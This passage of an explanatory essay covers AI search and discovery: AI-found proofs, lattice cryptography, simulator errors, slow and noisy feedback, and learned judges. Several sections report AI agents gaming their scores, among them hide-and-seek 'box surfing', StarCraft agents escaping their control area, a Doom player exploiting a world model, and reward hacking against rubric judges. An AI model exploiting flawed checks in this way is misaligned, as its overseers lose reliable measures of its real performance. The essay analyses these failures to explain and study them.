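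Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Experts were wrong about ETH, but the algorithm doesn't let anyone schedule flights or break codes faster.

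### How much else changed

These cases came from a much larger body of work. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that an AI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, as did proofs from both Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the VP versus VNP question is an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP.

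Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and most complexity theorists believed that VP ≠ VNP. The surprise was that a proof arrived so soon, and from a machine. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of proofs he had already written, and that he did not imagine it would be finding proofs itself within five years.

### Lattice cryptography

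Encryption relies on assumptions much like Gasarch's. Nobody has proved that the problems behind it are hard, and much of the evidence is that skilled people have failed to solve them. The newer American standards ML-KEM, for exchanging secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular patterns of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step from one point to another is easy in two dimensions but seems to be very hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer.

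On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model and proofs checked in Lean. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice cryptography, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain problems on specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. A typical quasi-polynomial quantity is n^(log₂ n), which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for the exponential 2^n.

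The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but they expect the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

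Lean could check whether the algorithm works as described, but not what it means for a bank or a government. That depends on the exact systems in use, what quantum computers can do and how quickly the attack improves. A panel had to assess those implications, and part of its answer was a forecast.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, a form of encryption already considered outdated.

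### Persistence, and ideas from far away

Patel thinks AI succeeds in mathematics because it combines great persistence with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different fields. The unit distance result fits this account well. In the article by Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, argues that a human was unlikely to find the result. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, one in 10,000 would meet all four.

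The situation resembles a Go search that assigns a good move a very low prior probability and stops before trying it. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the article could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

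Gowers first understood that the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, while a program might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, and suspects that this one needs few. Even so, he bet in May that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away. The autumn's results suggest that he was right, though mathematicians will need time to work out how many new ideas those proofs contain.

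In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord objects that finding proofs is only one part of mathematics. Someone must first ask the right question, and there are more possible statements that fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by working through them all. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can pick out important questions or open up new fields, as the inventors of probability theory did. He adds that it is hard to train a model to ask better questions because nobody has a good way to score them automatically.

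Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both views can be right. Erdős posed the unit distance problem and Impagliazzo and Paturi stated ETH, so these results show that AI can answer questions people have already made precise. How far this extends outside mathematics depends on how often the important questions there are already precise. Patel argues that they are in AI research, where a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient.

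The mathematician Terence Tao raises a different problem, which is that the public mainly sees AI's successes and not its many failures. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with Patel apparently recorded before the unit distance result, he said that AI had helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems. Almost all of those 50 had attracted next to no earlier work. Systematic studies found a success rate of perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem. He also thought that the run of solutions by AI alone had stopped. That view was soon out of date, but his point about selection still applies. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity that OpenAI's models solved under 10% of the problems they received for the October release. The two lists of problems are too different for a proper comparison, but this looks like a large improvement on 1% or 2%, especially since the October problems were major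 ones.

Tao also regards a solved problem as a kind of proxy for understanding. Mathematicians value hard problems partly because solving them usually produces understanding, and a program might solve one without producing any. He is not very worried, because people can study each step of a formal proof. The simpler proofs that followed the refutation of ETH show this beginning to happen. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

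### What the models still needed

AlphaTensor used a method transferred from games, but the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture had no opponent and no list of legal moves. A language model can write down any idea that can be expressed in words or symbols, so its search can include approaches that no designer thought to list.

Somebody could check the answer in all of these discoveries. AlphaEvolve needs a scorer at every step. In the unit distance case, people did the outside check only at the end, but a competent reader can usually tell whether a proof is valid. The check also has to be hard to fool. Tao warns that a proof checker used in training must have no loopholes, because a system under training is very good at finding them.

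A reliable check makes a low success rate useful. Suppose a model tries 600 open problems and solves 1% of them. Someone with a proof checker can identify the six correct proofs with little effort. Otherwise, experts would have to read 600 plausible manuscripts, and Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

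## When the simulator is missing or wrong

A Go program can test an odd move by playing the game out, because the simulated game has exactly the same rules as the real one. Robotics and fusion engineers have only approximate simulators, and many fields have no usable simulator. A plan that works in an approximate simulator may fail in the real world, and searching harder for the best plan can make that more likely.

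### Why search picks out errors

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 plans that would each succeed half the time. A simulator estimates each plan's chance of success with random errors, and about two thirds of its estimates fall within 10 percentage points of the truth. The engineer picks the plan with the highest estimate. That estimate will usually be a little over 80%, but the plan will succeed only half the time.

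Now suppose one of the plans is better than the rest and would succeed 70% of the time. The engineer will pick it only about one time in eight, because errors in the estimates usually make some other plan look better. With ten plans instead of 1,000, the engineer would pick it about two times in three, so in this case considering more plans makes the choice worse.

A wide search does less harm when the plans differ a lot in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the simulator's errors do, about half of the best-looking plan's apparent advantage is real, and a wider search still finds better plans on average. An approximate simulator can therefore be very useful, as long as its errors are small compared with the differences between plans.

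AlphaZero's estimates of a position contain errors too, but the program can correct them by looking further ahead, since the rules determine who wins. Looking further ahead in a wrong simulator doesn't correct the simulator's own errors. Experts are therefore probably wrong when they reject a move that a strong Go program rates highly. If engineers reject a plan that scores well in an approximate simulator, the plan may be a discovery, or it may depend on a part of the simulator that nobody has checked.

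Real simulators have systematic faults as well as random errors, and a program can learn to exploit the faults. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment from 2020 in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let players push themselves along without touching the ground.

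The same training also produced strategies that would work in a real playground. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. Box surfing also won games, so the score did not distinguish it from these strategies.

In another case, Jakob Foerster recalls that his team's agents in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought quite well, which raised the agents' scores. The team had assumed the agents were learning to fight, and discovered what was happening only by watching the battles.

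### How small errors add up

Errors also accumulate over a long plan. If a simulator has a 1% chance of departing from reality at each step, it predicts an entire 100-step plan correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability is about 90% for a 10-step plan and below 1% for a 500-step plan. To predict a 100-step plan correctly 90% of the time, the simulator would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every departure as fatal, and many real plans still work after small departures.

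The simulation lemma, a standard result in the theory of learning by trial and error, limits how far off a simulator's estimate of a plan's value can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

- V is the plan's true value, meaning the total reward it earns, where each step earns between 0 and 1.
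- V̂ is the value that the simulator gives the plan.
- γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100.
- ε_R is the largest error in the simulator's reward for a single step.
- ε_T measures how much the simulator's probabilities for the next situation differ from the true ones. Half of ε_T is the largest chance that the simulator goes wrong at one step, so a 1% chance corresponds to an ε_T of 0.02.

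The error from mispredicting rewards grows in proportion to the horizon, while the error from mispredicting what happens next grows with the square of the horizon. This is because a longer plan has more steps at which the simulator can go wrong, and each mistake can affect more of the steps that follow. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that when a plan earns only a single score at the end, as in Go, the error from mispredicting what happens next is at most the number of steps times the error per step, so it no longer grows with the square of the horizon.

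For a horizon of 100 and a 1% chance of error per step, the lemma allows the estimate to be off by 99 when the largest possible value is 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overcounts because it keeps adding errors after the simulator has already diverged from reality. They prove a tighter limit, about 50 in this example, and show that no better one is possible under the same assumptions.

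An engineer who picks the best plan in the simulator can lose up to twice the limit, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen plan and underestimate the true best one. The lemma also assumes that the error per step stays below some level in every situation. In practice, engineers measure the error in situations they have data for, and a search may well choose a plan that leads outside them. A simulator that is wrong 1% of the time in testing could be wrong far more often along the path the search chooses.

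One precaution is to look only a short way ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that some researchers simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* analyses another, which is to train a model to predict a plan's final score without simulating the steps in between. The error then no longer grows with the length of the plan, although the score of a long plan may itself be hard to predict. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvements have to come from how people train the simulator, because mathematicians cannot tighten the limit much further.

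### Two controllers that worked outside the simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a strategy found in a simulator is used in the real world. Engineers have narrowed it enough for systems trained in simulation to do some demanding tasks. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly in simulation. Swift raced three human champions around a course of seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest race was about half a second quicker than the best human time.

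The team's first simulator left out some effects of airflow on the drone and some errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. They flew the drone on the real course, recorded how its behaviour differed from the simulation, and added a model of those differences to the simulator. They then trained Swift further in the corrected simulator.

Swift flew a shorter line than the human pilots and kept its motors closer to their limits. This was superb flying, but closer to improving a known approach than to finding a strategy that experts had dismissed. Swift also had not been trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can often keep flying after one. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former league champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

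A fusion experiment produced a clearer surprise. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, away from the walls. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne by setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Experiments in that machine last only a few seconds, so the network could not have learned by trial and error there.

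The team trained the network in a physics simulator instead and took precautions against the simulator's errors. They varied properties of the plasma that they could not measure exactly, so that the network could not rely on any one value. They also discouraged it from entering states that they knew the simulator modeled poorly. The network then controlled the real plasma without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

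Martin Riedmiller, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says that physicists who had spent years refining their own controllers had not thought this possible. In one experiment, the network steadied the plasma with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team then retrained the network without access to those coils.

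The simulator was accurate enough for the odd strategy to work in the real machine. But the score left out wear on the equipment, because its designers assumed nobody would use the coils that way. Experts had avoided the strategy for a good reason, so their surprise that it worked did not mean they were wrong to reject it.

Later work made this kind of control more practical. In 2023 DeepMind researchers reported that they had made plasma shapes up to 65% more accurate and cut training time by at least two-thirds. In 2024 a Princeton-led team trained a controller that avoided a common plasma instability in an American tokamak, using a model learned from past experiments instead of a physics simulator.

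Swift and the plasma controller both measure what is happening many times a second and adjust. A small error in the simulator therefore leads to a small deviation, which the controller can correct before it grows. A plan whose steps are fixed in advance doesn't allow for such corrections.

### Searching on the real object

When real-world trials are cheap and harmless, a search doesn't need a simulator. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used a chip whose cells and connections a computer could rearrange to search for a circuit that could distinguish two tones, one ten times the frequency of the other. His program started with 50 random arrangements. It tested each one on the chip, then kept and recombined the better ones, repeating this process for about 5,000 generations.

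The resulting circuit did the task well with fewer than 40 cells and without the clock that engineers normally use to time such a circuit. Some of its cells had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It apparently used physical effects between neighbouring parts of the chip. The standard design model leaves out these effects, so a search in a simulator based on that model could not have found the circuit.

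Thompson's circuit also worked less well on a different area of the same chip, and it was reliable only within the temperature range in which it had evolved.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors, the parts that normally set the rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of producing a steady signal of its own. The test sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal looked steady enough over that time.

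Running a search on physical hardware removes the simulator's faults, but the score can still be wrong. There are also more ways to satisfy a bad score on hardware than in a simulator, because anything in the room might affect the result. Thompson could run about 250,000 trials because a failed circuit wasted only a few seconds. A failed trial on a real tokamak or patient would be far more serious.

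### Pinball and the limits of prediction

People can't predict some systems far ahead even when they know the rules perfectly. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) illustrates this with an idealised, frictionless table on which a ball bounces between three round disks. The goal is to keep the ball bouncing between them as long as possible.

Two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance d apart, meet a disk at slightly different angles because the disk is curved. The angles differ by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius, and bouncing doubles the difference to at least 2d/R. If the next disk is a distance L away, the paths will be at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach it. With a radius of 2 cm and a distance of 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold at every bounce.

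If the ball's position is uncertain by the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the centre of the next disk might miss it completely. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the ball's position and its speed, so the initial uncertainty can't be made much smaller. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

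Better instruments help little. Making the first measurement a million times more precise extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, because each bounce multiplies the error by five. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's argument, adds that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they cannot predict its exact behavior.

The calculation is sound, but it concerns prediction, and a player needs control. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. A commenter in the online discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* takes this as an objection to the argument, since a capable agent acts to keep events within the range it can manage. The plasma controller similarly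 corrects the plasma thousands of times a second, before small disturbances can grow.

The online post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same argument would rule out successful human planning, yet humans make plans that work in a world full of chaotic systems. The post accepts that chaos sets limits, but says the important question is whether people have already exploited most of the world's predictable structure. The pinball calculation cannot show how much of that structure is left to exploit.

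Chaos rules out some kinds of surprising strategy, namely plans that depend on a long chain of sensitive events and can't be corrected along the way. A search in a simulator could still produce such a plan, because a simulated pinball can start from an exactly known position and follow the same path every time. The pinball argument gives little reason to expect a low limit on skill when an agent can observe and correct as it goes, or can choose a route that avoids the sensitive events.

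### When the rules change afterwards

A simulator can also be right while a program trains in it and become wrong later. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested what happens to fixed strategies when a game's rules change. One of their games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They get 6 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0.

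The researchers ran tournaments among 30 strategies, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered versions. The average results of 27 strategies changed significantly at the 99% confidence level. Results varied most for strategies that always cooperate or always defect, and much less for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and its variants.

Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed nothing because the players' incentives stayed the same. But when the researchers gave the highest payoff for cooperating against a defector, the more cooperative strategies did best.

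Poker was less sensitive. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes, with 1,000 hands for each pair. Making players swap hands before showing them shifted the split of the money by about 9 percentage points on average, and restricting the allowed bets shifted it by about 7. Reordering the hand rankings had less effect.

The finding about 27 of 30 strategies is less alarming than it sounds. The two players' scores in each match add up to one, so what one strategy loses another gains, and the average over all the strategies cannot fall. Several of the altered payoffs also reversed the aim of the game. The poker strategies were simple. Even under normal rules, one of the most elaborate started with as much money as an opponent that acted at random and finished with only about a quarter of the money. None of the strategies could learn, so the experiment does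 not show how a trained program such as Libratus would handle such changes.

A program like AlphaZero could retrain under new rules within hours if its developers knew them. Outside games, conditions may change without notice. A supplier may change a part, or opponents may learn to recognise a tactic, as French players in Diplomacy might learn to attack a naval Germany. A strategy that search has fitted closely to the old conditions may then do worse than a cruder one that depends on fewer details.

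### Learning a simulator from data

Where nobody can write down the rules, a neural network called a world model can learn from recordings to predict what happens next. In December 2018 Stein observed that programs struggled to predict video more than a few frames ahead, which made them nearly useless for planning. World models have improved a lot since, but programs that train inside them still exploit their errors.

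In an early example from 2018, which Dharna and colleagues retell, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a world model on the video game Doom, then trained a player to dodge fireballs entirely inside the model. The player discovered that certain movements stopped the model's monsters from firing, and could even make a fireball vanish as it formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the player had reached situations far from the model's training data, where the model's predictions were wrong. They got better results by making the predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable.

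Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can generate a photorealistic world from a text description and let a user or program move around in it in real time. In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), DeepMind researchers had an AI agent practise in city scenes made by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. A version of the language model Gemini scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the separate tasks set in natural landscapes, where the agent had not practised.

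Nobody had to write rules for these worlds or a scorer for each task. But the test tasks also took place inside Genie 3, so the experiment could not test whether the agent had learned anything that was true only there. The experiment also relied on Gemini's scores as a proxy for success.

Robots provide a stricter test because it is clear whether a robot has succeeded at a task such as lifting a bottle. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports that a model trained only on simulated demonstrations could handle objects with a real robot. The model's developers varied the simulated scenes widely, much as the fusion team varied the properties of the plasma. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a system called LUMOS that practised skills inside a learned model and then used them on a real robot without further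 adjustment. The survey also notes that Google DeepMind's robotics team has tested its controllers inside a simulator built on Veo, a video-generating model.

Learned models can sometimes beat hand-programmed simulators. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, reports that training robot controllers inside a video model, using a system called World-Gymnast, improved them more than training them in conventional simulators did. The survey still names exploitation of the simulator as the central risk. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to let the controller change only a little at a time while it trains in a learned model. The controller is then less likely to exploit the model's errors, but presumably also less likely to reach a very unusual strategy.

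*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several world models on the same robot tasks. Training controllers inside a learned model improved their performance in an ordinary simulator, but large gaps remained on real robots, especially in tasks that involve sustained contact with an object.

One of their experiments used three world models that predict touch as well as vision, each connected to a program that turned its predictions into movements. In simulation, one model succeeded every time at plugging in a cable, but all three failed every time at lifting a bottle. A controller with no world model lifted the bottle in 80% of attempts.

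The experiment also showed that a simulator whose predictions look accurate may not be useful. The model Genie Envisioner predicted touch better than the model Vidar by one standard measure of similarity, but it never plugged in the cable, while Vidar did so 70% of the time. Jin and colleagues think success depends on details, such as the exact moment of contact, that barely affect a measure of overall similarity.

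A simulator learned from recordings of what people and machines have done is likely to be most accurate about familiar actions, which is a weakness when the aim is to find surprising strategies. The same would apply to simulated people or company networks. A strategy that nobody has tried may lead to situations missing from the recordings. The model's predictions might still be right, because new situations often combine familiar objects and movements, but somebody has to try the strategy in the real world to find out.

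*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that uses a controller's failures to further train the world model, so that the controller is less likely to exploit the same model errors in the next round of practice. When the failures come from a real robot, each round of correction also takes robot time.

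## When feedback is slow, costly or noisy

Engineers who don have a simulator they trust have to test ideas in the world. Each trial takes time and money, and its result depends partly on chance. Delay, cost and noise limit a search in different ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### Delay

The search in the earlier example first tried the odd Go move after about 4,000 simulations, which take AlphaGo Zero one second. A shop that tries one unusual idea a day would take eleven years to try 4,000.

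Running trials at the same time shortens the wait. A chain of 100 shops could try 4,000 ideas in 40 days. But in a search, the results of earlier trials also guide the choice of later ones, so some trials have to wait for others to finish. If every trial takes a year, a company gets ten rounds of learning in a decade, however many trials it runs in each round.

Some ideas take far longer to evaluate. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discuss the origins of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, the teenager Évariste Galois reached the same result by a route that led to group theory, but the French academy rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. Anyone who judged the two men only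 on the problem they solved would have had no reason to prefer Galois. The value of his approach became clear over roughly a century, as mathematicians and physicists found uses for it.

### Cost

Suppose one odd idea in 1,000 is good, and a trial costs $10,000 and always gives the right answer. A budget of $1 million buys 100 trials, and the chance that they include a good idea is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 4,000 trials the chance is 98%, but they cost $40 million. A failure may also hurt someone, which is why a lawyer can't test hundreds of odd arguments on clients' cases to find one that works.

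Building a system's training setup also costs money. In *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (December 2025), Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel agreed that it was possible, but doubted that it was worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the biologist's next small task.

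### Noise

Suppose that a new teaching method raises exam marks by 1 point on average, and that marks have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers teach one group of pupils the new way and another the old way. The number of pupils they need in each group is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

- σ is the standard deviation of the marks, here 25.
- δ is the difference the researchers want to detect, here 1.
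- z₁ is 1.96, which holds the chance of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%.
- z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Statisticians call this chance the test's power.

The result is 2 × 625 × 7.85, or about 9,800 pupils per group. Detecting a 5-point gain would take only about 390 per group, because the number needed falls with the square of the difference. Testing 1,000 methods that might each add 1 point would take nearly ten million pupils, not counting those taught the old way. A real trial would need still more, because pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their marks are not independent.

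Financial markets are noisier. Suppose a trading strategy gains 0.05% a day on average, roughly 13% a year, and its daily results have a standard deviation of 1%. Comparing the strategy with a fixed return of zero involves only one group, so the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. The trader still needs about 3,100 trading days, or more than 12 years, to detect the gain with the same reliability, and the market may change in that time.

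### False discoveries

Noisy results are most misleading when good ideas are rare. Suppose researchers test 100,000 odd ideas, of which 100 are good, and their test approves 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. It approves 80 good ideas and 4,995 bad ones, so only about 1.6% of the approved ideas are good. If half the ideas had been good, about 94% of the approved ideas would have been good.

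Noisy feedback makes surprising strategies harder to confirm than expected ones, almost by definition. Experts are wrong about some of the ideas they dismiss, but if their judgement is any good, those ideas will have a low success rate overall. An expert who discounts one positive trial of a strange idea is therefore usually right, though the same habit will sometimes lead the expert to miss a discovery. Go avoids this problem because its rules determine who won.

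Repeating the test removes most of the bad ideas. A second round on the 5,075 approved ideas leaves 64 good ones and about 250 bad ones, and a third leaves 51 good and 12 or 13 bad, so about 80% of the remaining ideas are good. The two extra rounds add only about 5% to the number of tests, but they also reject 29 of the 80 good ideas that passed the first round. The calculation assumes that each test makes its mistakes independently. If a bad idea passed because of a fault in the test itself, it will pass again.

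### Verifier's law and grindability

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the importance of checking into a rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

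- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check tracks the real quality of a solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem on which AlphaEvolve made progress, has all five properties. Wei's example of the opposite is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

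Wei supports the law by observing that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark results therefore show that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check, but provide little evidence about how it would do on other tasks. The law's strict proportionality is a figure of speech, since nobody has measured it.

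Patel argues that AI can be slow to improve at a task even when the result is easy to check. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he asks why AI had made much slower progress at using a computer, for example to order goods or book an event, than at mathematics and coding. Anyone can see whether an order went through, but a developer can't send a thousand copies of a model through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Patel uses "grindability" to mean how far a task can be reset and repeated many times in parallel from the same starting point. Coding is grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a half-finished program and ask each to add the same feature.

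Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, so computer use is not a clean test of his idea. He expects the obstacle to shrink once AI can build faithful copies of websites for other AI systems to practise on.

Patel sees no such workaround for starting a business, trading, winning court cases or winning elections. Each attempt has to take place in the real world, the result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same year with one decision changed. He also blames the way models learn, because they need vastly more examples than people do. Founders do learn from two or three companies. If future models could learn as much from each attempt, grindability would matter less.

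### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which of many actions produced a result. When a thousand coding agents start from identical copies of a program and some succeed, the cause must be something the successful ones did differently. But two companies that open in different years face different customers, interest rates and competitors. If one fails, its founders may have made a mistake, or they may have started just before a recession.

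A common starting point would greatly reduce the number of pupils needed in the teaching example, because most of the 25-point standard deviation comes from differences between pupils. Suppose researchers could teach a pupil one way, record the mark, return the pupil to exactly the same state and teach the other way. If the difference between the two marks had a standard deviation of 5 points, they would need about 200 pupils instead of two groups of 9,800. A Go program can return to an earlier position at any time, but researchers can't undo what a pupil has learned.

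Long tasks make the problem worse. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord compares two ways of training a language model. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, or piece of a word. A model learning by trial and error on machine-checkable tasks may write thousands or even millions of tokens before getting a single bit of feedback on whether it succeeded.

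The result of trying a surprising strategy usually carries much less than one bit of information. A yes-or-no result carries one bit only if both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, its result carries about 0.01 bits on average, because failure is almost certain.

### Making do with fewer trials

A product with many users can provide a large number of trials. Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model is trained on more than 400 million requests a day and scored on whether programmers accept its suggested edits. This works because the users want much the same thing from the model. A model that advises one company on its strategy gets a handful of results a year, and they may not apply to the next company.

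Better priors reduce the number of trials a search needs and make its successes more believable. If one in ten of the ideas a system picks is good, instead of one in 1,000, it needs about ten trials on average to find a good one. With the same imperfect test as before, 64% of the ideas that pass would be good, instead of 1.6%.

But KataGo learned its good priors by playing enormous numbers of games, and that much feedback isn't available here. A language model trained on what experts write will probably reproduce many of their doubts about odd ideas. Knowledge from another field can sometimes help by giving a reason to expect an odd idea to work, as number theory did with the unit distance problem.

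Patel also suggests that a model could build its own simulations of its work and practise in them, which he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, an early version of this for video games, plays dozens of imagined games for every step of a real one. It can probably beat a human novice when both have had two hours with a new Atari game. Patel calls the wider idea speculative because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

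### Proxies and learned judges

The most common response to slow feedback is to measure a faster substitute. Doctors measure a drug's effect on blood pressure within weeks instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. For written work, developers increasingly use a learned judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. They often give the judge a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and how many points each item is worth.

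Experts need time to write a rubric. Brendan Foody's company, Mercor, recruits experts to help train AI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he says Mercor pays some poets $150 an hour, and that they may write rubrics for grading a model's poems. He admits that much of the difficulty is knowing who is a good poet. Once the rubric exists, though, a judge can apply it to thousands of poems.

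Models trained to judge other models' work can do it well. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, using a second model to grade the proofs and a third to check the grades. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel takes this as a sign that such grading works even without a formal proof checker. He also suspects that such judges are why coding models now write tidier code.

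The trouble starts when a model trains against a judge for long enough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging many scores removes the noise but leaves the bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Training raises the score, and exploiting the bias may be easier than improving the quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, credits Leo Gao and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the gap between the score and the true quality widens predictably. When many answers are generated and the one with the highest score is kept, they found that the gain in true quality follows roughly d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants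 that depend on the judge. Quality peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

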